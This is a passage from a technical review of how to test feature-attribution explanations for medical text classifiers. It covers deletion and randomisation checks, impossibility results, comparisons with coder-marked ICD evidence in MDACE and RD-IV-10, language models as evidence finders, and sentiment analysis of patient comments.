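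- **Choose a less disruptive replacement.** Without such training, a mask token, or a setting that stops the model from attending to the word, did the least damage. Replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more. So, often, did averaging over plausible substitutes, which Covert and colleagues consider the most principled choice. Plausible substitutes may carry a meaning of their own.
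- **Retrain after deletion.** Hooker and colleagues remove the top-ranked features from the data and train again, so that the shortened inputs are no longer unfamiliar. This tests many explanations at once, and on a new model instead of the one in use.
- **Plant a known cue.** *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses pairs of texts that differ by a known edit, such as an added sentiment word, and checks whether the attribution finds the features inside the model that the edit changed. A hospital could add "Ward 7B" to notes in the same way, confirm that the output moves, and see whether the ward name rises to the top of the explanation.

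Training on masked text seems the best of these methods for a team that builds its own classifier, although the evidence for it is incomplete. After such training, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 percentage points on one dataset and from 33.9 to 22.1 on another. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar text had inflated the earlier scores. But a model trained on text with missing words may also spread its reliance over more words, which lowers comprehensiveness too. Edin and colleagues list this study among eleven whose comparisons between models may mislead. Hospitals that buy a classifier usually can't retrain it, so planted cues are the most practical option for them.

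### Random weights and repeated runs

A program that highlights every medical dictionary term in a note would highlight the same words whatever model it was meant to explain. Doctors would still like the result, and it might do well on deletion tests, since a clinical classifier probably relies on medical terms.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test for this. The analyst replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, either all at once, layer by layer from the output down, or in a single layer at a time. After each change, the analyst explains the same text again and compares the rankings, usually with Spearman's correlation:

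$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of tokens. The dictionary program would score 1. A method that depends on what the model learned should score near 0. In a related test, the analyst trains a new model on shuffled labels and checks that its explanations differ from the original ones.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, two popular methods for images, do not depend on the model's parameters or training data. Integrated gradients did better in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). On an image model, the correlation between its attributions before and after randomization fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

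The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes specially built image tasks on which guided backpropagation passes. The test can rule a method out, but it can't show that a method is right, because purely random scores would pass perfectly.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) use a more graded version in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They take pairs of models, some trained from different random seeds and some with random weights, and measure how much their internal activity differs on the same text. A good method's explanations should differ more when the internal activity differs more. They combine this with a masking test, a random control and other measures on three text tasks, and find that gradient-based methods do best overall.

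Repeat-run stability is simpler to measure. The analyst explains the same text with the same model several times and compares the sets of top tokens, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) defines stability as the overlap between two lists, calculated as the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of 20 tokens that share 18 have an index of 18/22, or 0.82. If they share 10, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. This check matters for LIME and sampled Shapley values because they use random sampling. Occlusion and integrated gradients don't, so they score 1 whether or not they are faithful to the model.

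### What the impossibility results prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what users can infer from some attribution scores. The result covers methods that satisfy both completeness (the adding-up property) and linearity. A linear method scores each feature on its own whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

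A score from a complete attribution method doesn't show whether increasing an input would raise the output. For example, suppose a model's only input is a blood marker, and its output is 0.2 at the baseline value of 0 and 0.7 at the patient's value of 5. Any complete method must give the marker a score of +0.5, the difference between the two outputs. The score is the same whether the output is still rising at 5 or peaked at 4 and is now falling, so someone who reads +0.5 as "a higher value would raise the output" would be wrong in the second case.

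Bilodeau and colleagues show that this happens for any two behaviours near the input, as long as the model can take flexible enough shapes elsewhere, as neural networks can. Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide between two such behaviours. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's worst-case chances of being right under each. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1,$$

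which a coin toss also achieves. This is a statement about guarantees, and it doesn't mean that every SHAP score is noise. A user who knows more about the model than its general type may do better.

The experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested whether the scores could predict the effect of a small change in a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

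None of the data was text, and the theorem does not apply directly to text because its proof needs features that can take more than a few values, whereas a word is either present or absent. The practical warning still applies. In "denies chest pain", the Shapley value of "chest pain" was +0.37, but deleting the phrase lowered the output by only 0.04. Deleting a phrase is a better way to measure the effect of its removal than relying on its Shapley value.

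Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend settling on an exact question and then querying the model directly, which they show works given enough queries. Their theorem does not cover linear models, which SHAP and integrated gradients explain correctly. It covers very small changes to the input, for which the plain gradient is reliable but those two methods may not be.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no full ranking of correlated features can be both faithful to the model and stable across retraining. Such features are common in notes full of synonyms and repetition. Equally good models can rely on different features from a correlated group. For example, one model may use "angina" where a retrained version uses "chest pain". A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between them, so some instability after retraining is not a flaw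 in the explanation method.

### SHAP, integrated gradients and GPT-4o on medical abstracts

Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) applied a deletion test to a medical classifier in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*. They had trained BioLinkBERT, a transformer for biomedical text, to judge from an abstract whether a clinical study was methodologically rigorous. The model classified 87.9% of the validation abstracts correctly.

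For the test, they chose 200 abstracts, with equal numbers from each tenth of the probability scale. This sample included far more borderline cases than a random one would, and accuracy on it was only 70.5%. They explained each prediction with SHAP's Partition Explainer, integrated gradients and GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

GPT-4o served as a perturbation method. It first masked each token alone, then chose 10 to 30 further combinations to mask in each of ten rounds, and received the classifier's output each time. Finally, it scored every token. In one version it received only the number of tokens, while in the other it also received the tokens themselves and the criteria that human appraisers use.

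Some words count against rigour, such as "pilot", and masking them should raise the probability. Zhou and colleagues therefore masked the $K_p$ positive and $K_n$ negative tokens separately:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K_p+K_n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K_p}\bigl[P(x)-P(x^{(i)})\bigr]+\sum_{j=1}^{K_n}\bigl[P(x^{(j)})-P(x)\bigr]\right).$$

| Method | All tokens | Positive tokens | Negative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
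| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, number of tokens only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens and criteria | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

The 95% intervals for SHAP (0.200 to 0.244) and integrated gradients (0.202 to 0.247) are nearly identical. GPT-4o's scores were far lower, and masking the tokens it labeled negative lowered the probability when it should have raised it. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had swapped the positive and negative signs, but reversing them made the results worse. Restricting the analysis to correctly classified abstracts made no notable difference.

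GPT-4o's negative tokens look much like a random selection. The classifier gave an empty text an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, while the sampled abstracts must have averaged about 50%, so masking almost any large group of tokens would tend to lower that probability. Zhou and colleagues did not include a random ranking, which would have shown whether GPT-4o's negative tokens differ from a random selection and how good 0.22 is on this model.

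GPT-4o failed even though it already had the result of masking each token alone and could have produced ordinary occlusion scores by copying out those differences. It struggled to turn hundreds of results into a table of numbers, although a short program can do the arithmetic exactly. Each abstract also cost about a dollar to process. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to an inherent limitation of language models, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it used one set of prompts and a model version from November 2024 that newer models have far surpassed.

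### How two methods can tie and still disagree

SHAP and integrated gradients had nearly the same AOPC, but across all 80,901 tokens their scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.367. Part of the reason is that AOPC depends on the order of the tokens, not the size of their scores. If one method scores three words 0.9, 0.02 and 0.01 and another scores them 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, their AOPC is identical. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two methods also ranked the tokens differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.275.

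The main reason is probably that most tokens hardly affect the output. The abstracts averaged about 400 tokens. Suppose only ten of them matter, and two methods rank those ten identically but put the other 390 in random order. The output falls identically for both methods over the first ten steps and then stays flat, so the AOPC is the same, but the expected Spearman correlation over all 400 tokens is only about 0.07. The words that Zhou and colleagues list fit this explanation, since both methods gave high importance to terms such as "cohort", "pilot" and "blind".

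Interchangeable words have a similar effect. If the classifier treats "randomized" and "randomly" alike, two methods can rank them in opposite orders and produce the same curve. The software also contributed, because the Partition Explainer used only 86 masked copies for a 512-token text. Many neighbouring tokens must therefore have shared one score, while integrated gradients scored each token separately. The two methods tied overall, but the table shows that integrated gradients did better on positive tokens and SHAP on negative ones.

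Zhou and colleagues consider both methods suitable for their classifier, which seems fair for finding influential words in general. But the five words highlighted in a single abstract may differ between the methods. Comparing the top tokens abstract by abstract would show how often that happens.

Such low correlations are normal. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared methods on a small transformer and five text datasets. Kendall's τ between LIME and integrated gradients ranged from 0.11 to 0.29, while Zhou and colleagues' figure for SHAP and integrated gradients was 0.19. It was higher, from 0.39 to 0.55, between integrated gradients and a version of SHAP that builds on them. Closely related methods agree because they do similar calculations, and they can share the same mistake. Neely and colleagues therefore argue against using agreement as a test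 of validity, since no method is an established standard for the others.

### Five methods on the same medical abstracts

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues measured how much attribution methods disagree on DeBERTa-v3, the model that sorted abstracts without training on labelled ones. They compared SHAP, LIME, occlusion, input-times-gradient and a method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients. For each method they took the 20 tokens with the largest scores, then calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of methods. The average was 0.27, which means that two lists typically shared eight or nine tokens. That is well above chance, since two random lists from an abstract with 200 different tokens would share about two. Still, more than half of the tokens a reader sees depend on the choice of method.

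SHAP and LIME agreed most (0.31), followed by the two gradient methods (0.30). SHAP and the attention method agreed least (0.19). Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, because SHAP and LIME ran with one fixed seed and 1,000 masked copies each, and nobody measured how much their lists changed between seeds.

The study's main claim is that methods agree more in categories where the model is more accurate:

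| Category | Correct labels among 1,000 abstracts | Average overlap in one abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms | 85.7% | 0.33 |
| Cardiovascular | 84.2% | 0.28 |
| Digestive | 76.7% | 0.30 |
| Nervous system | 74.5% | 0.24 |
| General | 6.0% | 0.17 |

The table doesn't show that attribution methods disagree more when the model is wrong. The model labelled all five abstracts correctly, including the general one, although it got only 6% of that category right. Each overlap figure also comes from a single abstract, and Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues picked abstracts with unmistakable clinical terms. Another choice of five could easily reorder the column, and the published standard deviations describe variation between pairs of methods, not between texts. Testing whether disagreement is linked to error would take several hundred abstracts, with right and wrong predictions compared within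 each category. If the link held up, a hospital could use disagreement as a warning that a prediction is unreliable.

The error analysis uses SHAP on five abstracts from the general category that the model placed in other categories. One is the lung biopsy study. The model classified two others, on kidney damage and on bleeding in kidney failure, as cardiovascular, apparently because of "hemodynamic" and "atherosclerosis" in the first and "pressure" and "blood" in the second. It classified an abstract on throat infection as a neoplasm, but the top tokens were "it" and "diagnose", which don't explain that choice. The fifth abstract describes how infected cells turn malignant, and the model chose neoplasms because of "malignancy", "tumor" and "carcinoma". This looks more like a questionable label in the dataset than an error by the model.

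These cases suggest that a single word can make the model misclassify an abstract, but five examples can't show how often this happens. The study also didn't run a deletion test, so it is unclear which of the five methods was most faithful. Masking "biopsy" and rerunning the model would be a quick way to test that word's effect.

### A minimum set of checks

None of these tests has an agreed pass mark, so a study should report its figures next to those for a random ranking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, notes that methods whose scores add up by design pass the adding-up test trivially, so for them it checks only the arithmetic. A reasonable minimum for a medical classifier is:

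| Check | Procedure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Explain the same 20 texts with ten random seeds | The top ten words change between runs, usually because there are too few samples |
| Adding up | For SHAP or integrated gradients, compare the total score with the difference between the two outputs | The totals don't match, so the method needs more samples or steps |
| Deletion with a control | Measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the method and for random rankings | The output falls no faster than it does with random masking |
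| Another replacement | Repeat the deletion test with a different way of hiding words | The best method changes, so the result depends on the unnatural text |
| Random weights | Randomise the model from the last layer down and explain the texts again | The same words stay highlighted, so the scores describe the text and not the model |
| Planted cue | Add a word that is known to change the output | The word is missing from the top of the list, so the method could miss a real shortcut too |

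## Comparing explanations with the evidence medical coders mark

Researchers compare a model's highlights with evidence spans that people marked in advance to measure whether the highlights would help a billing coder check a suggested code. They have done this more thoroughly for ICD coding than for other kinds of medical text, partly because billing codes already need supporting text.

ICD coding is also a hard test for attribution methods. The US version of ICD-10 has about 69,000 diagnosis codes, and the hospital charts in the MDACE dataset average 19,372 tokens and 11 codes. Each code needs its own explanation, and the evidence for it is often a single span of about two tokens.

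### How coders built MDACE

For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired professional coders to annotate 302 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. One team coded all 302 as hospital stays and marked *sufficient* evidence, meaning enough to justify each code. A second team coded 52 of the same admissions for doctors' fees and marked *complete* evidence, meaning every passage that supports a code. The second team marked 5,563 spans in its 52 admissions, more than the 3,936 the first team marked in all 302.

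Scoring underrates models' explanations when coders mark only enough evidence to support a code instead of every relevant mention. If a summary mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked one mention, a model that highlights a different one gets no credit under strict scoring. Beckh and colleagues found that models often highlight the same term in several places, and the extra highlights count as errors.

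Before the main work began, pairs of coders marked the same three charts independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.53 for hospital stays and 0.24 for doctors' fees. After the coders discussed their differences and a supervisor settled those that remained, α rose to 0.97 and 0.96. *Code Like Humans* (2025), a study of AI agents for medical coding, cites the later figures as a sign of quality. Those figures show that coders can resolve their disagreements, but the earlier ones better indicate how closely two coders working alone would agree. Some of the early disagreement was harmless, such as when two coders marked the same finding in different places.

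The marks also contain errors. Cheng and colleagues found "effusions" marked where the evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions", and their software couldn't join separated words into one span. Beckh and colleagues found "in the distant past" marked as evidence of former smoking, without the word "smoked". They also compared the two teams on the notes both had coded. Sufficient evidence should be part of the complete evidence, but this held for only 55 of the 331 codes the teams shared.

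MDACE's coders assigned codes from scratch, which is the dataset's most disputed feature. For hospital stays, they confirmed only 2,370 of the 5,250 codes in the original records. Missing operation notes account for about a third of the gap, and changes in coding rules may explain some of the rest. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* objects that the fresh coding makes models look worse than they are. Of the eight codes that PLM-ICD, a widely used transformer for ICD coding, ranks highest for an admission, 78% match the original codes but only 55% match MDACE's. *Code Like Humans* considers the fresh coding a strength, because other researchers doubt that the original codes are a reliable standard. PLM-ICD's lower score on MDACE can't settle the disagreement, since a model trained on the original codes would also have learned the original coders' mistakes.

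The dispute affects explanations too, because researchers usually score the highlights for every code in MDACE, including codes the model did not predict. In Beckh and colleagues' test, the better model missed 212 of the 586 codes. The highlight for a missed code marks the closest thing to support that the model found, and a coder using the system would never see that highlight.

### RD-IV-10

A team based mainly at the University of Manchester built a second dataset, RD-IV-10, for *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*. It contains 150 discharge summaries from the newer MIMIC-IV database. Annotators received each summary with the codes the hospital had assigned and highlighted everything that supported each code, including drugs and indirect signs. They made 5,391 annotations, or about 36 per summary, compared with 14 in MDACE. Their annotations were also longer, averaging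 5.4 tokens compared with 2.1 in MDACE.

The annotators were two medical graduates, not professional coders. One marked all 150 summaries, and the other checked some of the codes in 13 of them. The token F1 between their marks was only 53.3%.

Some of the published examples look wrong. The evidence for long-term use of anticoagulants includes aspirin and Plavix, which are antiplatelet drugs and have their own codes. A model that correctly highlighted only "warfarin" would lose points for leaving them out. One piece of evidence for type 2 diabetes is a blood glucose reading of 113, which is too low to diagnose it.

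The annotators found no support for 199 of the 2,422 codes. The Manchester team mostly blames errors by the hospital's coders. Another reason, according to *From Documents to Spans*, is that those coders read the whole chart, while MIMIC-IV's public release contains only part of it. For that study, a language model searched MIMIC-IV summaries for evidence and found none for 20.6% of 1.77 million assigned codes. It may have missed some, but models trained on these summaries are probably learning to predict many codes that the text does not justify. A faithful explanation of such a prediction would have to show weak or irrelevant cues.

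### Counting the matches

Suppose a coder marks "pleural effusion" and the model highlights "moderate pleural effusion". Two of the model's three tokens are correct, so precision is 2/3. The model found both of the coder's tokens, so recall is 1. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times\tfrac23\times1}{\tfrac23+1}=0.8.$$

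An exact span match requires the same words from start to finish, so this highlight fails despite its high F1. Position-independent versions of both measures ignore where in the document the words appear:

| Coder marks | Model highlights | Token F1 | Position-independent token F1 | Exact span match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pleural effusion | moderate pleural effusion | 0.8 | 0.8 | no |
| peptic ulcer disease | peptic | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
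| hypertension (in the history) | hypertension (in the discharge diagnosis) | 0 | 1 | no, unless position is ignored |
| hypertension | high blood pressure | 0 | 0 | no |

Ignoring position when matching words corrects for evidence that the coder saw but didn't mark. It can also count mistakes as matches, and Cheng and colleagues give the example of "hr", which can mean "hour" or "heart rate". None of these measures counts a synonym as a match.

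The second row comes from one of their models. In a sample of 50 spans, it reproduced 30 of the 33 single-token spans exactly but only 3 of the 17 longer ones.

Researchers also have to decide how high a token's score must be for it to count as highlighted. They either set a threshold using annotated examples or take a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens. This choice can affect F1 as much as the choice of attribution method.

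### From a physician's judgement to measured overlap

Before MDACE, researchers asked experts to judge models' explanations. In 2018, Mullenbach and colleagues trained CAML, a convolutional network with separate attention weights for each code. They extracted the snippets with the most attention, and a physician judged how informative these were. Later papers copied the approach, but every new model needed new ratings, and a rating showed only that an expert found a snippet convincing.

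Other researchers explained a proxy, a simpler model trained to imitate the coding model. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze did this to make explanations more faithful, in work first released in 2021. Kim and colleagues used a linear proxy in 2022, but according to Edin and colleagues, its explanations were no better than those from attention. A proxy's weights describe the original model only to the extent that the two models work alike.

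Cheng and colleagues measured how well CAML's attention matched the evidence medical coders had marked. They trained CAML three times and got an average token F1 of 21.4%, with a standard deviation of 12.0 points because one version scored far higher than the other two. A physician's good opinion of one trained version might therefore not have held for another. A newer convolutional network reached 36.2%, and 43.0% when they also trained its attention on the marked evidence.

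Edin and colleagues, in the study that introduced AttInGrad (attention multiplied by a gradient score), set out to match that kind of result without training on marked evidence. They used a modified PLM-ICD and tried three kinds of robustness training, which aim to stop a model from relying on irrelevant tokens:

- **Gradient regularisation** penalises large gradients, so that small changes to a token affect the model less.
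- **Adversarial noise** trains the model on slightly altered embeddings, chosen to cause the largest errors.
- **Token masking** hides about 90% of the input, keeps the part that the model needs most, and trains the model to give the same output from that part alone.

They trained ten copies of each model and tested them on 61 admissions from MDACE:

| Explanation | What the model was trained on | Token F1 | Codes with no highlight | Marked tokens found by the top five |
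|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | codes | 36.6% | 21.1% | 40.3% |
| Attention | codes and marked evidence | 42.2% | 13.5% | 45.3% |
| Integrated gradients | codes | 31.9% | 5.2% | 37.1% |
| Integrated gradients | codes and marked evidence | 32.2% | 4.8% | 38.4% |
| AttInGrad | codes | 41.5% | 3.0% | 44.9% |
| AttInGrad | codes, with token masking | 41.9% | 2.8% | 45.5% |
| AttInGrad | codes and marked evidence | 43.0% | 1.2% | 46.6% |

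AttInGrad with token masking did about as well as attention trained on marked evidence, and it rarely left a code without a highlight. Nearly all the improvement came from AttInGrad. Token masking added 0.4 points to its F1, well within the variation between copies. The other two kinds of robustness training lowered F1 slightly.

Much of AttInGrad's advantage over plain attention arises because plain attention often gives high weights to brackets, line breaks and similar tokens. These tokens made up 32% of the test text but only 6% of the marked evidence. When Edin and colleagues set their scores to zero, plain attention's F1 rose from 36.5% to 40.2%. A hospital could quickly make the same change, but like the stopword filter in the kidney-stone study, it would only change which words are displayed as important, not what the model uses.

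### Near misses

A coder may need only a pointer to the right part of the page, so highlights with an F1 of 42% could still be useful. Beckh and colleagues therefore sorted highlights into categories that a user would recognise. An exact match has the same tokens as the human evidence. A proximate match includes at least one token from every marked span, and any extra tokens lie within ten tokens of the evidence. A partial match overlaps with the evidence but misses a span or includes tokens more than ten tokens away.

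They took two of Edin and colleagues' trained models, chosen for their good explanations, and applied AttInGrad to 586 cases. The best model, which was trained on marked evidence, found at least one correct token in about 80% of the cases. Exact matches were much rarer, and the two models had only 49 in common.

The 80% figure comes from a lenient test, since a single correct token counts as a match even if the other highlights are scattered across the summary. But the test excludes highlights that have the same meaning as the coder's evidence without overlapping it. Two of the study's authors read the highlights with no overlap and judged that about half were of this kind, often because the model had picked another mention of the same term. Counting those would raise the figure to nearly 90%, although they judged the words without their context.

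Some mismatches depend on what counts as evidence. The models highlighted "ACE", a class of blood pressure drugs, along with "hypertension", and "anxiety" along with "depression". Beckh and colleagues doubt that a drug should count, since doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. The annotators of RD-IV-10 accepted drugs and marked digoxin as evidence of atrial fibrillation. The same highlight could therefore be scored differently in the two datasets.

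Neither dataset can be used to score highlights for codes that a model assigns wrongly, because nobody marked evidence for codes that don't apply. Yet reviewers most need help with those codes, and a convincing highlight could persuade them to accept a wrong code. Beckh and colleagues recommend that studies at least report how many wrong codes they left out.

### Language models as evidence finders

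*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* also tested general-purpose language models, on 64 of the RD-IV-10 summaries. Each received a summary, one code and the code's description, and had to list the spans related to that code. The study compared their answers with PLM-ICD's attention and with an existing dataset that links medical terms to standard concepts. The figures below are for position-independent token matching:

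| Source of the highlights | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD's attention, top 200 tokens per code | 4.8% | 56.4% | 8.8% |
| Linked medical terms | 8.9% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 24.4% | 62.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 26.7% | 61.9% | 37.3% |

The gap between 8.8% and 37.3% is real, but the cutoff of 200 tokens exaggerates it. After removing repeats, PLM-ICD's highlights contained 120,777 tokens and the human evidence 10,269. If the highlights had included every one of the human tokens, F1 would still have been only

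$$\frac{2\times10{,}269}{120{,}777+10{,}269}=15.7\%.$$

In a separate test on the 50 most common codes, reducing the cutoff from 200 tokens to 50 raised PLM-ICD's F1 from 5.6% to 12.2%. Edin and colleagues tuned their threshold on annotated admissions, which helps explain why attention scored so much higher in their study. However, the cutoff doesn't fully explain PLM-ICD's low score. When matches had to be in the same position, its 200 tokens covered 32% of the human evidence, while Gemini covered 51% with far fewer tokens.

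Gemini also produced its highlights without access to PLM-ICD or its predictions, so it would highlight the same text whoever had assigned the code. If a coding model assigned pneumonia because of the words "Ward 7B", Gemini would still highlight "crackles". Its 37.3% measures how well a language model finds text that justifies a code, while PLM-ICD's 8.8% measures how closely the text it attends to resembles what a person would mark. A model that relies on odd cues should score badly on the second measure.

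The Manchester team's deletion tests suggest that the attention scores reflect information the model uses. When the team kept only the 200 tokens with the highest attention scores, 11% to 16% of the text, PLM-ICD's precision fell by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full set. Gemini's highlights may therefore suit a billing coder, but they can't replace PLM-ICD's own attributions for a developer, and interfaces shouldn't present them as explanations of PLM-ICD's predictions.

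A language model asked to justify a code may do so even when the code is wrong. The prompt in *From Documents to Spans* mentioned that there might be no evidence, and its language model reported none for a fifth of the codes. The prompt for Gemini did not mention this possibility. Hospitals should let the model report that it found no evidence, and should test the system on codes they know to be wrong.

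Gemini scored much higher when the prompt included examples. With annotations from five summaries, its F1 for hypertension rose from 32.2% to 66.4%. Recall hardly changed (93.0% to 94.0%), while precision rose from 19.5% to 51.3%. Gemini was already finding the evidence, and with the examples it marked less additional text, as the annotators usually did. A plausibility score therefore partly measures how well a system has learned its annotators' habits. Gemini 2 Flash is now an old model, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

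*From Documents to Spans* (2026) uses a single model with 8 billion parameters to write out evidence and then assign codes. On MDACE, 98.9% of the model's evidence appeared word for word in the record, and 74.5% overlapped with a span marked by a human coder. For 54.2% of the evidence, the shared tokens made up more than half of all tokens in either span. The evidence can influence the code because it is written first, but the study didn't test whether it does. One way to test this would be to replace the written evidence with another passage and see whether the code changes.

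### Does training on marked evidence make a model more faithful?

To train attention on marked evidence, Cheng and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{codes}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a,e).$$

The first term penalises wrong codes. The second measures how far the attention weights $a$ are from the tokens $e$ that the coder marked, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts. The model can lower the second term by starting to rely on the marked words, or by moving its attention to them while continuing to rely on something else.

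In Edin and colleagues' experiments, training on marked evidence raised the F1 of attention by 5.6 points but that of integrated gradients by only 0.3. If the model had come to rely more on the words that coders mark, both should have improved noticeably. They suspect that the training mostly repairs the faults of attention as an explanation. This is reasonable but not certain, because the test set was small and integrated gradients may be too crude to detect a modest change.

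A transformer could meet the training target and still use a shortcut. The last layer's numbers for "crackles" can also encode the ward name, so the final attention could be entirely on "crackles" while the prediction depended on "Ward 7B". The explanation would then be more plausible but also more misleading than before.

Edin and colleagues suggest that the training may also have the opposite effect, making attention more faithful by encouraging the network to keep each word's information at that word's own position. To test which effect is stronger, researchers could add to the training notes a ward name that predicts the label. They could then train one model with marked evidence and one without, and measure how far each model's output falls when the ward name is deleted.

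In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, marked evidence apparently didn't teach the model better reasons for its codes, since F1 was 58.3% without it and 58.1% with all of it. But only about 240 of the roughly 48,000 training records had marked evidence, which may have been too few to matter. In *From Documents to Spans*, where the model trained on 248 full documents, having it write the evidence before choosing codes raised F1 on MDACE from 36.8% to 43.9%. This gain doesn't prove that the evidence the model writes for a particular code is its reason for choosing that code.

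A more direct option is to use a model that can assign a code only by marking the text that supports it. The Manchester team trained such a tagger on 5,000 summaries that Gemini had annotated. Its exact-span F1 was 26.5%, compared with 18.2% for Gemini and 4.1% for PLM-ICD's attention. Its coding F1 was lower than PLM-ICD's when averaged equally over the 50 codes (53.5% against 61.1%), but nearly the same over all code assignments together (67.8% against 68.2%), so most of the loss was on rarer codes.

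### When to pay for annotation

Any hospital that shows highlights to coders needs some marked evidence of its own to measure how good the highlights are and to choose a sensible threshold. Even Edin and colleagues' "unsupervised" methods used 60 annotated admissions to set the threshold. The Manchester team paid its annotators £10 per summary, so a test set of this size need not be expensive, though professional coders may well cost more.

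Paying for training data with marked evidence is harder to justify. Beckh and colleagues recommend it when a system must reproduce the evidence exactly, because the model trained on such data had more exact matches and fewer complete misses. If the highlight only has to guide a coder to the right passage, they consider the expense optional. Cheng and colleagues found that annotating 181 charts raised the token F1 of attention from 32.0% to 36.2%, but increasing the number to 242 added only 0.6 points.

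No realistic annotation budget will cover every code. MDACE's coders worked for two months, and their hospital-stay annotations include 1,024 of the tens of thousands of codes in ICD-10. Each new version of the code system would need more annotation. *From Documents to Spans* addresses this problem with about 200,000 short phrases paired with codes. A language model extracted or wrote most of the phrases. Adding them to the 248 full documents raised F1 on MDACE from 43.9% to 57.2%. People checked a sample of 4,645 phrases and agreed that 97% supported the assigned code.

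Annotators' time is best spent on codes whose evidence varies in wording. In MDACE, the evidence for hypertension occurs 133 times but in only eight wordings, so a short list of terms would find most of it. The evidence for former smoking, by contrast, occurs 20 times in 19 wordings.

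## Explaining classifiers of patient reviews and mental-health text

Professional coders can mark the passages that justify a billing code because there are rules for what counts as evidence, but no such rules exist for opinions and moods. A reader can usually tell a complaint from a compliment, but software that works well on product reviews often misclassifies patients' comments, which contain many words that sound like complaints but aren't.

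### How health comments differ from film reviews

The word "cancer" in a patient's comment is usually just the reason for the appointment, whereas "awful" in a film review is almost always a criticism. *The Case of Aspect in Sentiment Analysis* (Žunić, Corcoran and Spasić, 2022) gives four comments on drugs that all mention a headache. Two are favourable, because the drug relieved the headache or didn't cause one, and two are unfavourable, because the drug failed to help or caused a headache. The word "no" is just as ambiguous, since it can appear in praise ("no side effects") or in a complaint ("no effect on my pain").

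Žunić and colleagues report that many sentiment tools do better when researchers leave out the symptom word. This informal occlusion test suggests that the word was moving the output in the wrong direction.

Patients also mix praise and complaints in one comment, as in "The nurse was lovely, but I waited three hours." Norman and colleagues gave their Norwegian classifier a separate "mixed" label for such comments. Suppose a simpler model returns only the probability that a comment is positive, and gives 0.50 to this comment, to "I had an appointment on Monday" and to an empty text. The attributions for the two comments still differ. The words about the nurse might total +0.35 and those about the wait −0.35, while every word about Monday scores close to zero. An analyst who looks only at the total, or who hides negative scores, will not see that the first comment is mixed.

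An NHS trust in Hull asked former breast-cancer patients to comment on an information video narrated by a computer-generated presenter, and 98 people responded with 167 sentences. Cheese, Bichoo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Explore Patient Perspectives on AI Avatars*, first scored the sentences with VADER, which uses a few rules to combine positive and negative word scores from a fixed list. When they read through the results, they found them unreliable. They think this is probably because VADER treats words such as "cancer" and "disease" as negative, although in this survey the words only named the subject.

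They switched to a RoBERTa model trained on tweets and, again by reading the results, judged that it classified the comments reliably. It rated 79 of the 98 responses as positive or neutral, and most of the negative ones were about the presenter.

Switching from VADER to RoBERTa probably improved the labels, but it made the reasons for them harder to see. Anyone can find "cancer" in VADER's word list, notice its negative score and change it. RoBERTa has no such list, and it could have a milder form of the same fault, since tweets about cancer are rarely positive. A quick check is to replace "cancer" with a neutral word in each comment and see whether the probability of a negative label falls. With only 98 comments, staff could also read them all. Attributions become more useful at the scale of a national survey such as the Friends and Family Test.

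### Word lists and word counts

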